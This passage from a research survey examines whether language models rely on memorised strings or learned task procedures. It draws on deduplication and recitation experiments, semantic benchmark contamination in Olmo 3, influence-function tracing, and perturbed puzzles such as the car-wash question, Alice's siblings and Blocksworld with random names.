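Kim and colleagues could not tell whether familiar strings or familiar content had helped their models. Other researchers have tried to separate the two by deleting strings from the training text, adding reworded test questions to it, and estimating which documents a particular answer depends on.

### Reciting text after its deletion

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, studied recitation, the ability that should depend most on having seen a particular string. Their experiment had four steps:

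1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and noted when it produced the next 25 exactly. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, this gave 151,598 memorised texts, each 50 tokens long.
3. They searched the training text for matches to these memorised texts and deleted them.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and gave it the same openings.

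The weakest filter deleted only exact copies of all 50 tokens. The stronger filters moved a 50-token window along the training text and deleted the window if it shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a memorised text.

| Shortest run that counted as a match | Training text deleted | Memorised texts the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
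| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

After the weakest filter, the new model could still recite about 60,000 texts that, by the 50-token test, it had never seen. Near-duplicates explain most of this. For example, the model could still recite the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution because the training text also contained a copy without the comma after "prosecutions" and another with "where in" for "wherein". A single changed token is enough to prevent an exact match. Other recited texts came from templates. One website that sells essays used the same sales pitch on every page and changed only the essay's title, so the model could still learn the pitch from other versions after one was deleted.

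The 5-token filter removed most near-duplicates too. The texts that remained were mainly patterns anyone could continue, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a title repeated over and over. One exception was a list of American presidents with their years in office, which the model continued from John Adams to James Madison. The model may have assembled the list from shorter fragments or from pages with a different layout.

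Liu and colleagues looked for close relatives of only a few surviving texts, because the search takes a lot of computation, but they found some every time. They found no surviving text that required anything more creative than adapting a neighbouring text or continuing a pattern. Memorised texts are also an unusual sample. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the exact-deletion experiment on another model, found that many memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate.

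In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that existing models were very unlikely to have seen, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and trained the models a little further on damaged copies. When they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, even a model with half a billion parameters learned to recite the original. Randomly changing the capitalization, as in "OlYmPIC DEbut", also generally worked, although it splits the words into quite different tokens. But cutting the text into 25-token chunks and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed. The chunks preserved much longer n-grams than the copies with half their tokens replaced, so the longest shared n-gram was a poor guide to what a model could learn from a text.

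For recitation, these results favour the string version, provided that "string" includes near-duplicates and fragments. The 10-token filter deleted less than 2% of the training text but stopped the new model from completing 97% of the memorised texts. However, a model has to remember exact wording, as it does a birthday, so the experiment reveals little about tasks that can be solved by a method. It does refute the common assumption that a model has not seen a text if no training document shares a long n-gram with it.

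### Why n-gram filters miss reworded questions

Developers rely on that assumption when they try to keep test questions out of the training text, a process known as decontamination. In 2020, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that test questions shared with GPT-3's training text. For GPT-4 it looked for shared runs of 50 characters, and for Llama 3 Meta looked for shared runs of 8 tokens. These checks take little compute, and they catch questions that someone has copied from a test and posted on a website.

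Searches for shared n-grams don't catch semantic duplicates. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The exercise calls for a function "to flatten a given nested list structure", that is, to turn lists inside lists into a single list. The reference solution keeps a stack of lists still to be processed. The training text of Olmo 3, an open model, contains a function that solves the same problem by calling itself on each inner list. Its description mentions "a list that may contain other lists". The two have no run of 13 words in common, but a programmer who had learned the function in the training text could easily solve the MBPP exercise.

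Spiesberger and colleagues collected many such pairs from Olmo 3's training text and checked how many of them the published filters would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: 13 words | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4: 50 characters | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the methods they tried, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

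These figures probably make the filters look worse than they are. Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated the training text, which removed many of the pairs that an n-gram filter could catch. The many remaining pairs are still a serious problem for anyone who treats a filtered benchmark as new to the model.

A shorter n would catch more near matches, but it would also match ordinary phrases. The 5-token filter in the recitation experiment deleted almost a third of the training text. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that accepts near matches as well as exact ones, and lists 36 test questions that only this tool flagged. Manual checks confirmed several as semantic contamination, including a question about direct and alternating current.

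### Searching Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of the text from Olmo 3's main training stage and all the data from its later stages. For the two programming benchmarks, they searched in this way:

1. They computed embeddings for every test problem and every training passage.
2. For each problem, they took the 0.1% of passages with the most similar embeddings and selected 100 of these from each of five training collections.
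3. They asked a Gemini model whether each passage was a semantic duplicate of the problem, and had a stronger Gemini model check the ones it flagged.

The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The definition is broad enough that a good textbook would contain duplicates of many exam questions, since a passage counts if it poses a more general problem or supplies the main insight needed for the test problem.

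Spiesberger and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the main training text and the first judge missed some true duplicates. But false matches would inflate the figures. In their manual check, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. Even a small error rate matters, because a problem needs only one match among 100 candidates. If the judges together accepted just 1% of non-duplicates, and their errors were independent, a problem with no duplicates would have a 63% chance of appearing to have one. The first judge made no such mistakes on clearly unrelated CodeForces pairs, so the true risk depends on how many candidates were near misses. The 76% is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the true figure could be lower.

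The search found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made up of logic-grid puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo's developers have since fixed the mistake. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that training stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies were probably responsible. Even if they were, 4.5 points is a small gain when half the test was in the training data, so exposure to a question evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can answer it.

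### Training on reworded questions

Finding duplicates does not show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates they made. They split each benchmark in half, trained the model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. The training questions came with worked solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5.

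MuSR, a collection of murder mysteries, was especially suitable because a program had generated each story from a logical outline of the suspects' means, motives and opportunities. Spiesberger and colleagues could therefore generate a different story from the same outline. For the ZebraLogic puzzles, they changed the clues' wording, their order or the objects in them, and for MBPP they wrote alternative Python solutions.

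| Benchmark and original accuracy | Training questions | Change on the half used for training | Change on the held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0% | Exact copies | +21.9 points | +21.3 points |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 |
| MBPP, 46.4% | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 |
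| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries it had not trained on as on those it had, and training on new stories helped as much as training on exact copies. Memorizing particular strings can't explain these results. The model seems to have learned how to solve this type of mystery, as the task version of the hypothesis predicts, perhaps largely from Claude's worked solutions.

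On MBPP, exact copies helped mostly with the exercises they copied, which looks like memorisation, while semantic duplicates helped both halves about equally. The held-out gain of 7.2 points is uncertain, however, because each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

ZebraLogic fits neither version well. Exact copies helped with held-out puzzles, as the task version predicts, but reworded puzzles of the same kind did not. One combination of changes made the model worse. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too unlike the test. Olmo 3 had also already seen about half the benchmark, so the "held-out" puzzles were not truly new to it.

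They also trained on non-duplicate passages with similar embeddings to see whether a shared topic was enough. Accuracy on MuSR barely changed, but even the closest passages in Olmo 3's training text were not much like MuSR mysteries. ZebraLogic offers a better comparison because most of its closest passages were easier logic-grid puzzles. Training on these lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%, so more training on similar tasks does not always help.

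Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. The related test for MuSR was another set of detective stories, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to the 24% expected from guessing. The related test for ZebraLogic was a set of school science questions. On HumanEval, a programming test that really is similar to MBPP, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on MBPP duplicates, so the model had apparently learned something about programming that was useful beyond MBPP.

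In the experiments so far, the extra training used nothing but duplicates, which is far from normal practice. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated a more natural dose. About 40% of the passages in the top 0.1% for an MBPP exercise were duplicates, so

0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples

Researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. They trained models on this mixture for ten passes, then compared each model with a copy trained only on ordinary examples.

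| Model | Advantage on the 125 duplicated mysteries | Advantage on the 125 held-out mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Olmo's advantage came partly from the comparison model getting worse in the second half of training. The amount of reworded text was also realistic only for each mystery taken separately. Together, murder mysteries made up 5% of the data, which is a lot for one kind of puzzle, and the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows that a modest share of reworded questions can raise a score by about ten points, but not that this has happened to MuSR scores.

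The MuSR results, together with the larger gains in the first experiment, are good evidence for the task version over the string version. But the MuSR results support the task version only for a narrow kind of task, since all the mysteries came from the same generator and had the same structure.

### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Adding duplicates shows what can help a model, but not which documents it learned from in the first place. The direct test would be to retrain the model without one document and see how its answer changes. With millions of documents, that is impossible. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

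influence of document on answer ≈ g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here g(text) is the gradient, a list of how much a small increase in each of the model's internal numbers would raise the log probability of that text. H⁻¹ adjusts for how the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, curves as those numbers change. Roughly, the influence is positive if the same changes to the model would make both the document and the answer more likely.

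Suppose a model had only two internal numbers and we ignored H⁻¹. If the gradient is (3, 1) for the answer and (2, 0) for document A, the influence of A is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, so training on A made the answer more likely. If document B has the gradient (−1, 1), its influence is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2, so training on B made the answer less likely.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked five million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A typical factual question was which mountain is the tallest in the world. For the reasoning questions, the models solved short arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, found the slope of a line between two points, or solved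 simple equations, and they wrote out their steps.

For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain why its factual figure was lower. For reasoning, Ruis and colleagues also counted cases in which different documents contained the separate steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

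Answers missing from the five million documents can't fully explain the low figures for the short sums, because a search found worked steps for 13 of the 20 questions in documents outside the top 500. For slopes and equations, the search found only three such steps, so the answers might have been missing. The low figures are therefore much more informative about arithmetic than about the other two tasks.

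For slopes, the better evidence is what the influential documents did contain. Among the top 100 were explanations or computer code for the formula

slope = (y₂ − y₁) ÷ (x₂ − x₁)

These appeared for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that strongly influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, as one would expect if knowing one fact doesn't help with recalling another. Question-and-answer pages from Stack Exchange, many of them about programming, appeared near the top of the reasoning rankings about ten times as often as they would by chance.

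Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving the answers. Their results favour the task version for reasoning. For facts, the results are closer to the string version, but they do not support exact matching, because some influential documents gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese.

Shared formatting could explain part of the correlation between slope questions, since the models' written solutions looked alike. Ruis and colleagues tested this with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. It is harder to rule out that the models relied on a few rare documents, which the study could easily have missed because it ranked only a sample of the training text. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics, and the documents they did find were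 relevant, which supports their view.

### Do influence functions find the right documents?

All of this assumes that the model learned the relevant thing from the documents with high influence scores. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Under the Influence* by retraining. For a fact such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they deleted the sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland, as well as sentences that mention only one of the two names if that name was rare enough. They then trained a second model without the deleted sentences. When the first model knew a fact and the second did not, the first had presumably learned it from the deleted sentences, so the influence function should rank those sentences highly.

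For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to a scaling step that favours short sentences. The method did better on some grammatical patterns. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern.

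The deletions lowered accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia by surprisingly little, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter may have missed some sentences, but models can also predict a fact from what they learned about each name separately, so they do not always need a sentence that states it.

This may be why comparisons between influence functions and ordinary keyword search are hard to interpret. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) traced facts through the whole training text of a model with 8 billion parameters, which avoids the sampling problem. Sindlinger and colleagues note that keyword search was still better at finding documents that state the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points to other comparisons in which influence functions did better.

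This means the top 500 documents for the Cohere models are not a reliable list of causes. The contrast between facts and reasoning is more robust, because the same method produced both sets of rankings and a general weakness would affect both. But the method could still favour documents full of symbols like x₁ and y₂ when the model's answer contains them. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test reasoning, and their models were much smaller. Ruis and colleagues separately removed highly ranked examples from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random examples, but nobody has run the same test with the documents about slopes.

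Changing what a model learns from tests more directly whether procedures matter. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained first on abstract, structured data did better when they later trained on ordinary language, computer code or mathematics. Little in the abstract data looks like the later text, so familiar strings are unlikely to explain the improvement. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning examples and found that difficult programming problems were among the most influential for mathematical reasoning.

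Both results count against the string version, but they also make the task version harder to define. If a programming problem can prepare a model for a mathematical one, then "similar tasks" must include tasks that share a procedure but differ in subject matter. The task version then has the same weakness as Cunningham's decomposition clause, unless its defenders say in advance which shared procedures make tasks similar.

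## Familiar puzzles with a detail changed

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on altered text, but they can alter the questions they ask it. They can keep the wording of a familiar question but change a detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong, or they can keep the problem and change only its names or numbers. A model that works the problem out should pass both tests. If its success depends on familiar strings, it should fail the first by giving the usual answer and the second because the strings are new.

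### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) recommended walking, which would have left the car at home.

The question resembles ordinary ones about short trips, where walking is usually the sensible answer. It is reasonable to assume that such questions are common in training text, but none of the studies below counted them.

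Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, gave the question to 53 models and made each choose between "drive", the correct answer, and "walk". Only 11 chose correctly on a single run, and five did so consistently over ten runs, according to felix089's summary. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. In a poll of more than 10,000 people, 71.5% chose "drive".

A correct answer is also less informative than it looks, because a model might simply favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this by varying the distance. They took seven open models and measured how strongly each favoured walking, without letting it reason first:

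score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

They did this for a car wash and a coffee shop at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model takes into account that the car must be at the car wash, distance should not affect its score, which should always favour driving. But in all seven models, the car-wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop score (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), although it was lower at every distance. Six models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

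The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only +0.9. Changing the destination to a car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5, which put the 10-metre score at −1.6, or odds of roughly 5 to 1 in favour of driving.

Li and colleagues conclude that the need for the car influences the decision but doesn't determine it. Adding on a log scale is the same as multiplying probabilities, so this resembles the trade-off between prior and likelihood in the cipher experiments. But the word "car" alone could explain the shift by making "drive" more likely, since the car-wash question mentions a car and the coffee-shop question need not.

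Another of their experiments avoids most of this problem. It uses 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a word or two, such as "couch" in one and "lamp" in the other. The edit removes a hidden condition, so the better choice changes too. Someone may need a vehicle to move a couch but can carry a lamp. For each pair, they calculated

selectivity = P(cautious choice when needed) − P(cautious choice when not needed)

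where the cautious choice is the one that satisfies the hidden condition. A model that always makes the cautious choice gets every trap right and has a selectivity of zero.

| Model | Cautious choice when needed | Cautious choice when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
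| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which their raters mostly agreed. All ten models they tested were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a real condition. This would be unexpected if models mostly gave the usual answer to a familiar question.

The exception is questions like the car-wash one, where something has to be present at the destination. The ten models answered 73% of these correctly, compared with 92% to 100% of other types. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The models were versions from July 2026, five months after the original car-wash question spread online, so some may have been trained on discussions of it.

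### Prompts that help, or seem to

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the answer to the car-wash question depends heavily on the surrounding instructions. Without any instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose driving in 20 attempts. When a short prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result, it chose driving 85% of the time. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts, even with extended thinking off.

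Jo then put the same four steps inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching product. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. This prompt asked the model to lead with specifics, which Jo thinks made it answer before reasoning. One response began "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly explained that the car had to be there. With the second profile, seven of the 20 responses mentioned this requirement, but only two of those seven recommended driving.

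These tests didn't include a matching question where walking is the right answer, so a prompt that merely made the model favour driving would also have looked successful. Such a bias probably doesn't fully explain the short prompt's success, because all 20 responses in Jo's main test of it on Sonnet 4.6 mentioned that the car was needed.

Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models and scored the results on pairs. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Another prompt was to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 made the cautious choice unnecessarily 31 percentage points more often, which a test using only the traps would have missed because its accuracy on them barely changed.

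### Harder traps and a correlation near zero

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, SaliTrap, from 1,145 requests for help with something that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request also includes prices, times or other numbers that invite a calculation. The model passes if it points out the problem instead of making a plan.

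The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight models passed less than 30%. These figures are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that had already caused a strong model to fail. Four of the 12 models, including the top two, were in the group used to select the requests.

Wu and colleagues also compared each request's difficulty with its naturalness, a language model's rating of how much the request read like something a real person would ask. The correlation was −0.059, so a straight-line relationship with naturalness explains about 0.35% of the variation in difficulty.

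The test is poorly suited to showing that familiar wording doesn't matter. The final set excluded requests with low naturalness ratings, which left a narrow range to compare. A natural sentence can also be made of unusual strings, and Wu and colleagues did not measure overlap with any training text. The direction of the effect is unclear, because familiar wording could make a request easier to interpret while making the usual response more likely, and the two effects could cancel out.

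Their other main claim is that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. They took responses in which a model had mentioned the problem but gone along with the request anyway, then asked again without the distracting task. Four models then gave a satisfactory answer more than 90% of the time. But the model had already shown the relevant knowledge in these cases, so the result doesn't extend to responses that never mentioned the problem, which made up 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's total.

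Prompting a model to check feasibility raised its SaliTrap score substantially. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that became more likely to judge any request impossible, even a feasible one, would also have improved.

### The same form with a different meaning

A similar problem arises when two sentences have the same form but need different interpretations. "The box was so heavy that the shelf broke" describes a cause and its result. "Ana was so glad that the shelf broke" can mean that the broken shelf was what pleased her. A reader has to use the meaning of the words to tell the two apart.

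*Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on English phrase patterns of this general kind, though the shelf sentences are only an illustration. Bonial, whose theory of context-directed extrapolation appeared earlier, is a co-author. One task used phrases that people understand easily but that are probably rare in training text. The other used phrases with identical grammar but different meanings. Performance dropped by more than 40% on the second task, even for OpenAI's o1.

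This suggests that a familiar pattern can mislead a model even when the words are new. That is a problem for the n-gram hypothesis, since two sentences can share a grammatical form and have hardly any words in common. The result fits Bonial's theory better, because the form could lead the model to use the wrong prior. But the result is dated, as o1 came out in 2024 and reasoning models have improved a great deal since then.

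### Alice's brothers and sisters

The opposite design keeps the problem the same and changes details that shouldn't matter. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used this template:

Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does each of her brothers have?

The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, for example, the answer is three. Nezhurina and colleagues made four variations with different values of N and M, none above seven, and gave each variation to a model at least 30 times.

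GPT-4 was almost always right on the fourth variation and almost never on the third, whether the prompt asked for careful thought or only the answer. Average accuracy across the variations was 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. Most other models scored well below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer.

One of the control questions used the same opening sentence but asked how many girls there were in total. The answer is again M + 1, and models that had failed the original question did well on this one, so the answer's general popularity can't explain the failures. This result counts against the strong string version of the hypothesis.

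The swings are harder to explain. The graded string version could explain them if the variations that models solved were more familiar, but Nezhurina and colleagues did not compare the variations with training text. The swings are hard to reconcile with the task version whatever that comparison would show, because all four variations are plainly the same task.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the puzzle became public, solved the original almost perfectly. It also handled a version with Bob in place of Alice, but did much worse on one with both. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the puzzle had leaked into its training data. They produced the same pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. This shows that leakage could explain the result, although a month is a short time for the puzzle to have reached the training data.

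The tests of reasoning models used a newer version, about male and female friends, to reduce this risk. The models' scores were only weakly related to their performance on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

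The last score is worse than one would expect from guessing small whole numbers, so that model was probably making the same mistake every time. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still varied strongly with the numbers in the puzzle. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less and averaged above 70% on the newer and harder versions. However, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether their training data included similar puzzles.

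### Planning with meaningless names

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem in which a program has to rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. If "stack" and "block" are replaced with meaningless names, the same sequence of moves still solves the problem, but the model has to read the question and write the plan in unfamiliar strings. The strong string version of the hypothesis predicts that models that solve the original problem will fail the renamed one, and for a while they mostly did.

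*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% with normal names, but no ordinary model reached 5% with disguised names. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% with normal names, 52.8% with disguised names and 37.3% with random strings. On Logistics, a planning problem about deliveries, it solved 94% with normal names and 52% with disguised ones, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

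Performance drops much less in more recent models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They let each model reason but not use tools. Their results now include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026.

| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Loss |
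|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best conventional planning program solved 234. On Blocksworld alone, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 45 problems with random names and 35 without them. These results refute the strong string version for planning, because long plans made of random names cannot closely resemble anything in the training text.

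Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognised the old problems under their new names, so a defender of the task version could attribute its success to recognition. It consistently identified Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure, but never identified the remaining four. If its success depended mainly on recognition, the random names should have hurt much more in the domains it didn't recognise. But its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. This comparison doesn't rule out that it relied on general experience with planning problems.

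Random names still made Gemini 3.1 Pro write many more reasoning tokens, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) measured the effect of disguise in smaller steps by giving an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems at five levels of disguise.

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved |
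|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

With 40 problems, the small rise at the end means nothing, but the graded string version does predict the overall decline. The disguise leaves the number and difficulty of the moves unchanged, but it could also make the text harder to keep track of, as it would for a person, so the decline may not come from a lack of matching strings.

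*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) disguised Blocksworld differently, as abstract rules for changing a network of points and links. Gemini 3 Pro could still find the shortest possible plan for some large problems. In one series, it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150, earlier than with ordinary blocks. Most of these problems were simpler than general Blocksworld problems because no tower contained more than one block that the goal required.

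Bohnet and colleagues also say that Gemini's successful plans stayed optimal. That is hard to reconcile with their overall figures for one main test, where about 58% of plans were valid but only 21% were optimal. When they put two goal blocks in each tower, about as many plans were valid but only 10% were optimal. Gemini seems to have had a good method for the simpler arrangement and a clumsier one for the harder.

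### How current the results are

The tests used models of very different ages, so a failure on one test and a success on another may only reflect two years of progress.

| Test | Newest models with results | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Car wash and similar pairs (Li) | July 2026 versions of ten models | The best is about as selective as the human raters; several still miss car-wash questions |
| Impossible requests (Wu) | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | About half passed, on requests selected to cause failure |
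| Same form, different meaning (Scivetti) | o1 | A drop of more than 40% |
| Alice and related puzzles (Nezhurina) | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | Small swings for o3-mini, large ones for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Planning with random names (Corrêa) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nearly as good as with normal names |

None of these studies tested the models that came out in autumn 2026. The grammar and Alice results come from models that companies have since replaced several times, and shouldn't be used as evidence about current ones. The car-wash and planning results are better evidence.

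### A memorised answer or a missing ability

One explanation for the car-wash failures, sometimes called the base model lens, is that next-token prediction leaves a model with strong habits, and later training adds better methods without removing them. On this view, when a question looks enough like a familiar one, the model answers from habit instead of using the better method.

In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If someone rewrites the riddle to say outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model may still answer "his mother". It would be strange to conclude from this that the model can't understand the word "father".

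The opposing view is that the model has no better method for the usual answer to override. On this view, the model is correct only when the usual answer happens to be right, so it fails when a changed detail makes that answer wrong. Both views predict the same wrong answer, so counting more failures won't show which is right.

Jo's "Short answer: Walk" response favours the base model lens, because the model then worked out why that answer was wrong. So do the SaliTrap responses that mentioned a problem and carried on. In both cases the model could do the relevant reasoning, at least once it had started writing. Li's distance experiment fits a weaker form of the lens. The car wash moved every model some way towards driving. If that shift was more than an association with the word "car", the habit didn't completely replace the reasoning.

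For older models on disguised Blocksworld, it is more plausible that they lack the ability to plan. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a translation from the disguised names back to the ordinary ones, its accuracy was 10%, compared with about 35% on ordinary Blocksworld. If the strange names had been the only obstacle, the two figures should have been close. GPT-4 may have struggled to translate and plan in the same response, but it seems unlikely that it could plan well and was held back only by the names.

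A better test would combine the two designs by disguising a question that has a tempting wrong answer. For example, the car wash could become an invented service for an invented object, with a short explanation of both. Under the base model lens, accuracy should rise because the unfamiliar wording no longer triggers the habit. If the model has no method for noticing that the object must be present, the disguise shouldn't help. Under the graded string version, accuracy should fall. The test would also need a matching disguised question in which the object can stay at home, to detect models that always take it along.

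Researchers could also look inside the model, as they did for addition. They could find the activity that favours "walk" in coffee-shop questions and suppress it during the car-wash question. If the model then chose driving for the car wash, but not for a gift card sold there, it must already have had the ability, because the intervention would have added no information about cars. Li and colleagues suggest tracing the model's internal process on matched pairs like theirs, but so far they have measured only the models' answers and probabilities.

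## Invented languages and rules that no training text contains

Giving Blocksworld random names leaves its rules unchanged, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised it. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating a task's rules at random. The strings are then almost certainly new to the model, and the particular rules usually are too, although the general kind of task may still be familiar.

### Random languages with three states

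The simplest tests of this kind use finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time and, after each letter, moves to one of a fixed set of states according to a table. Some states are accepting, and the automaton's language is the set of strings that leave it in one of them. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) filled in these tables at random for automata with three states and the letters a, b and c.

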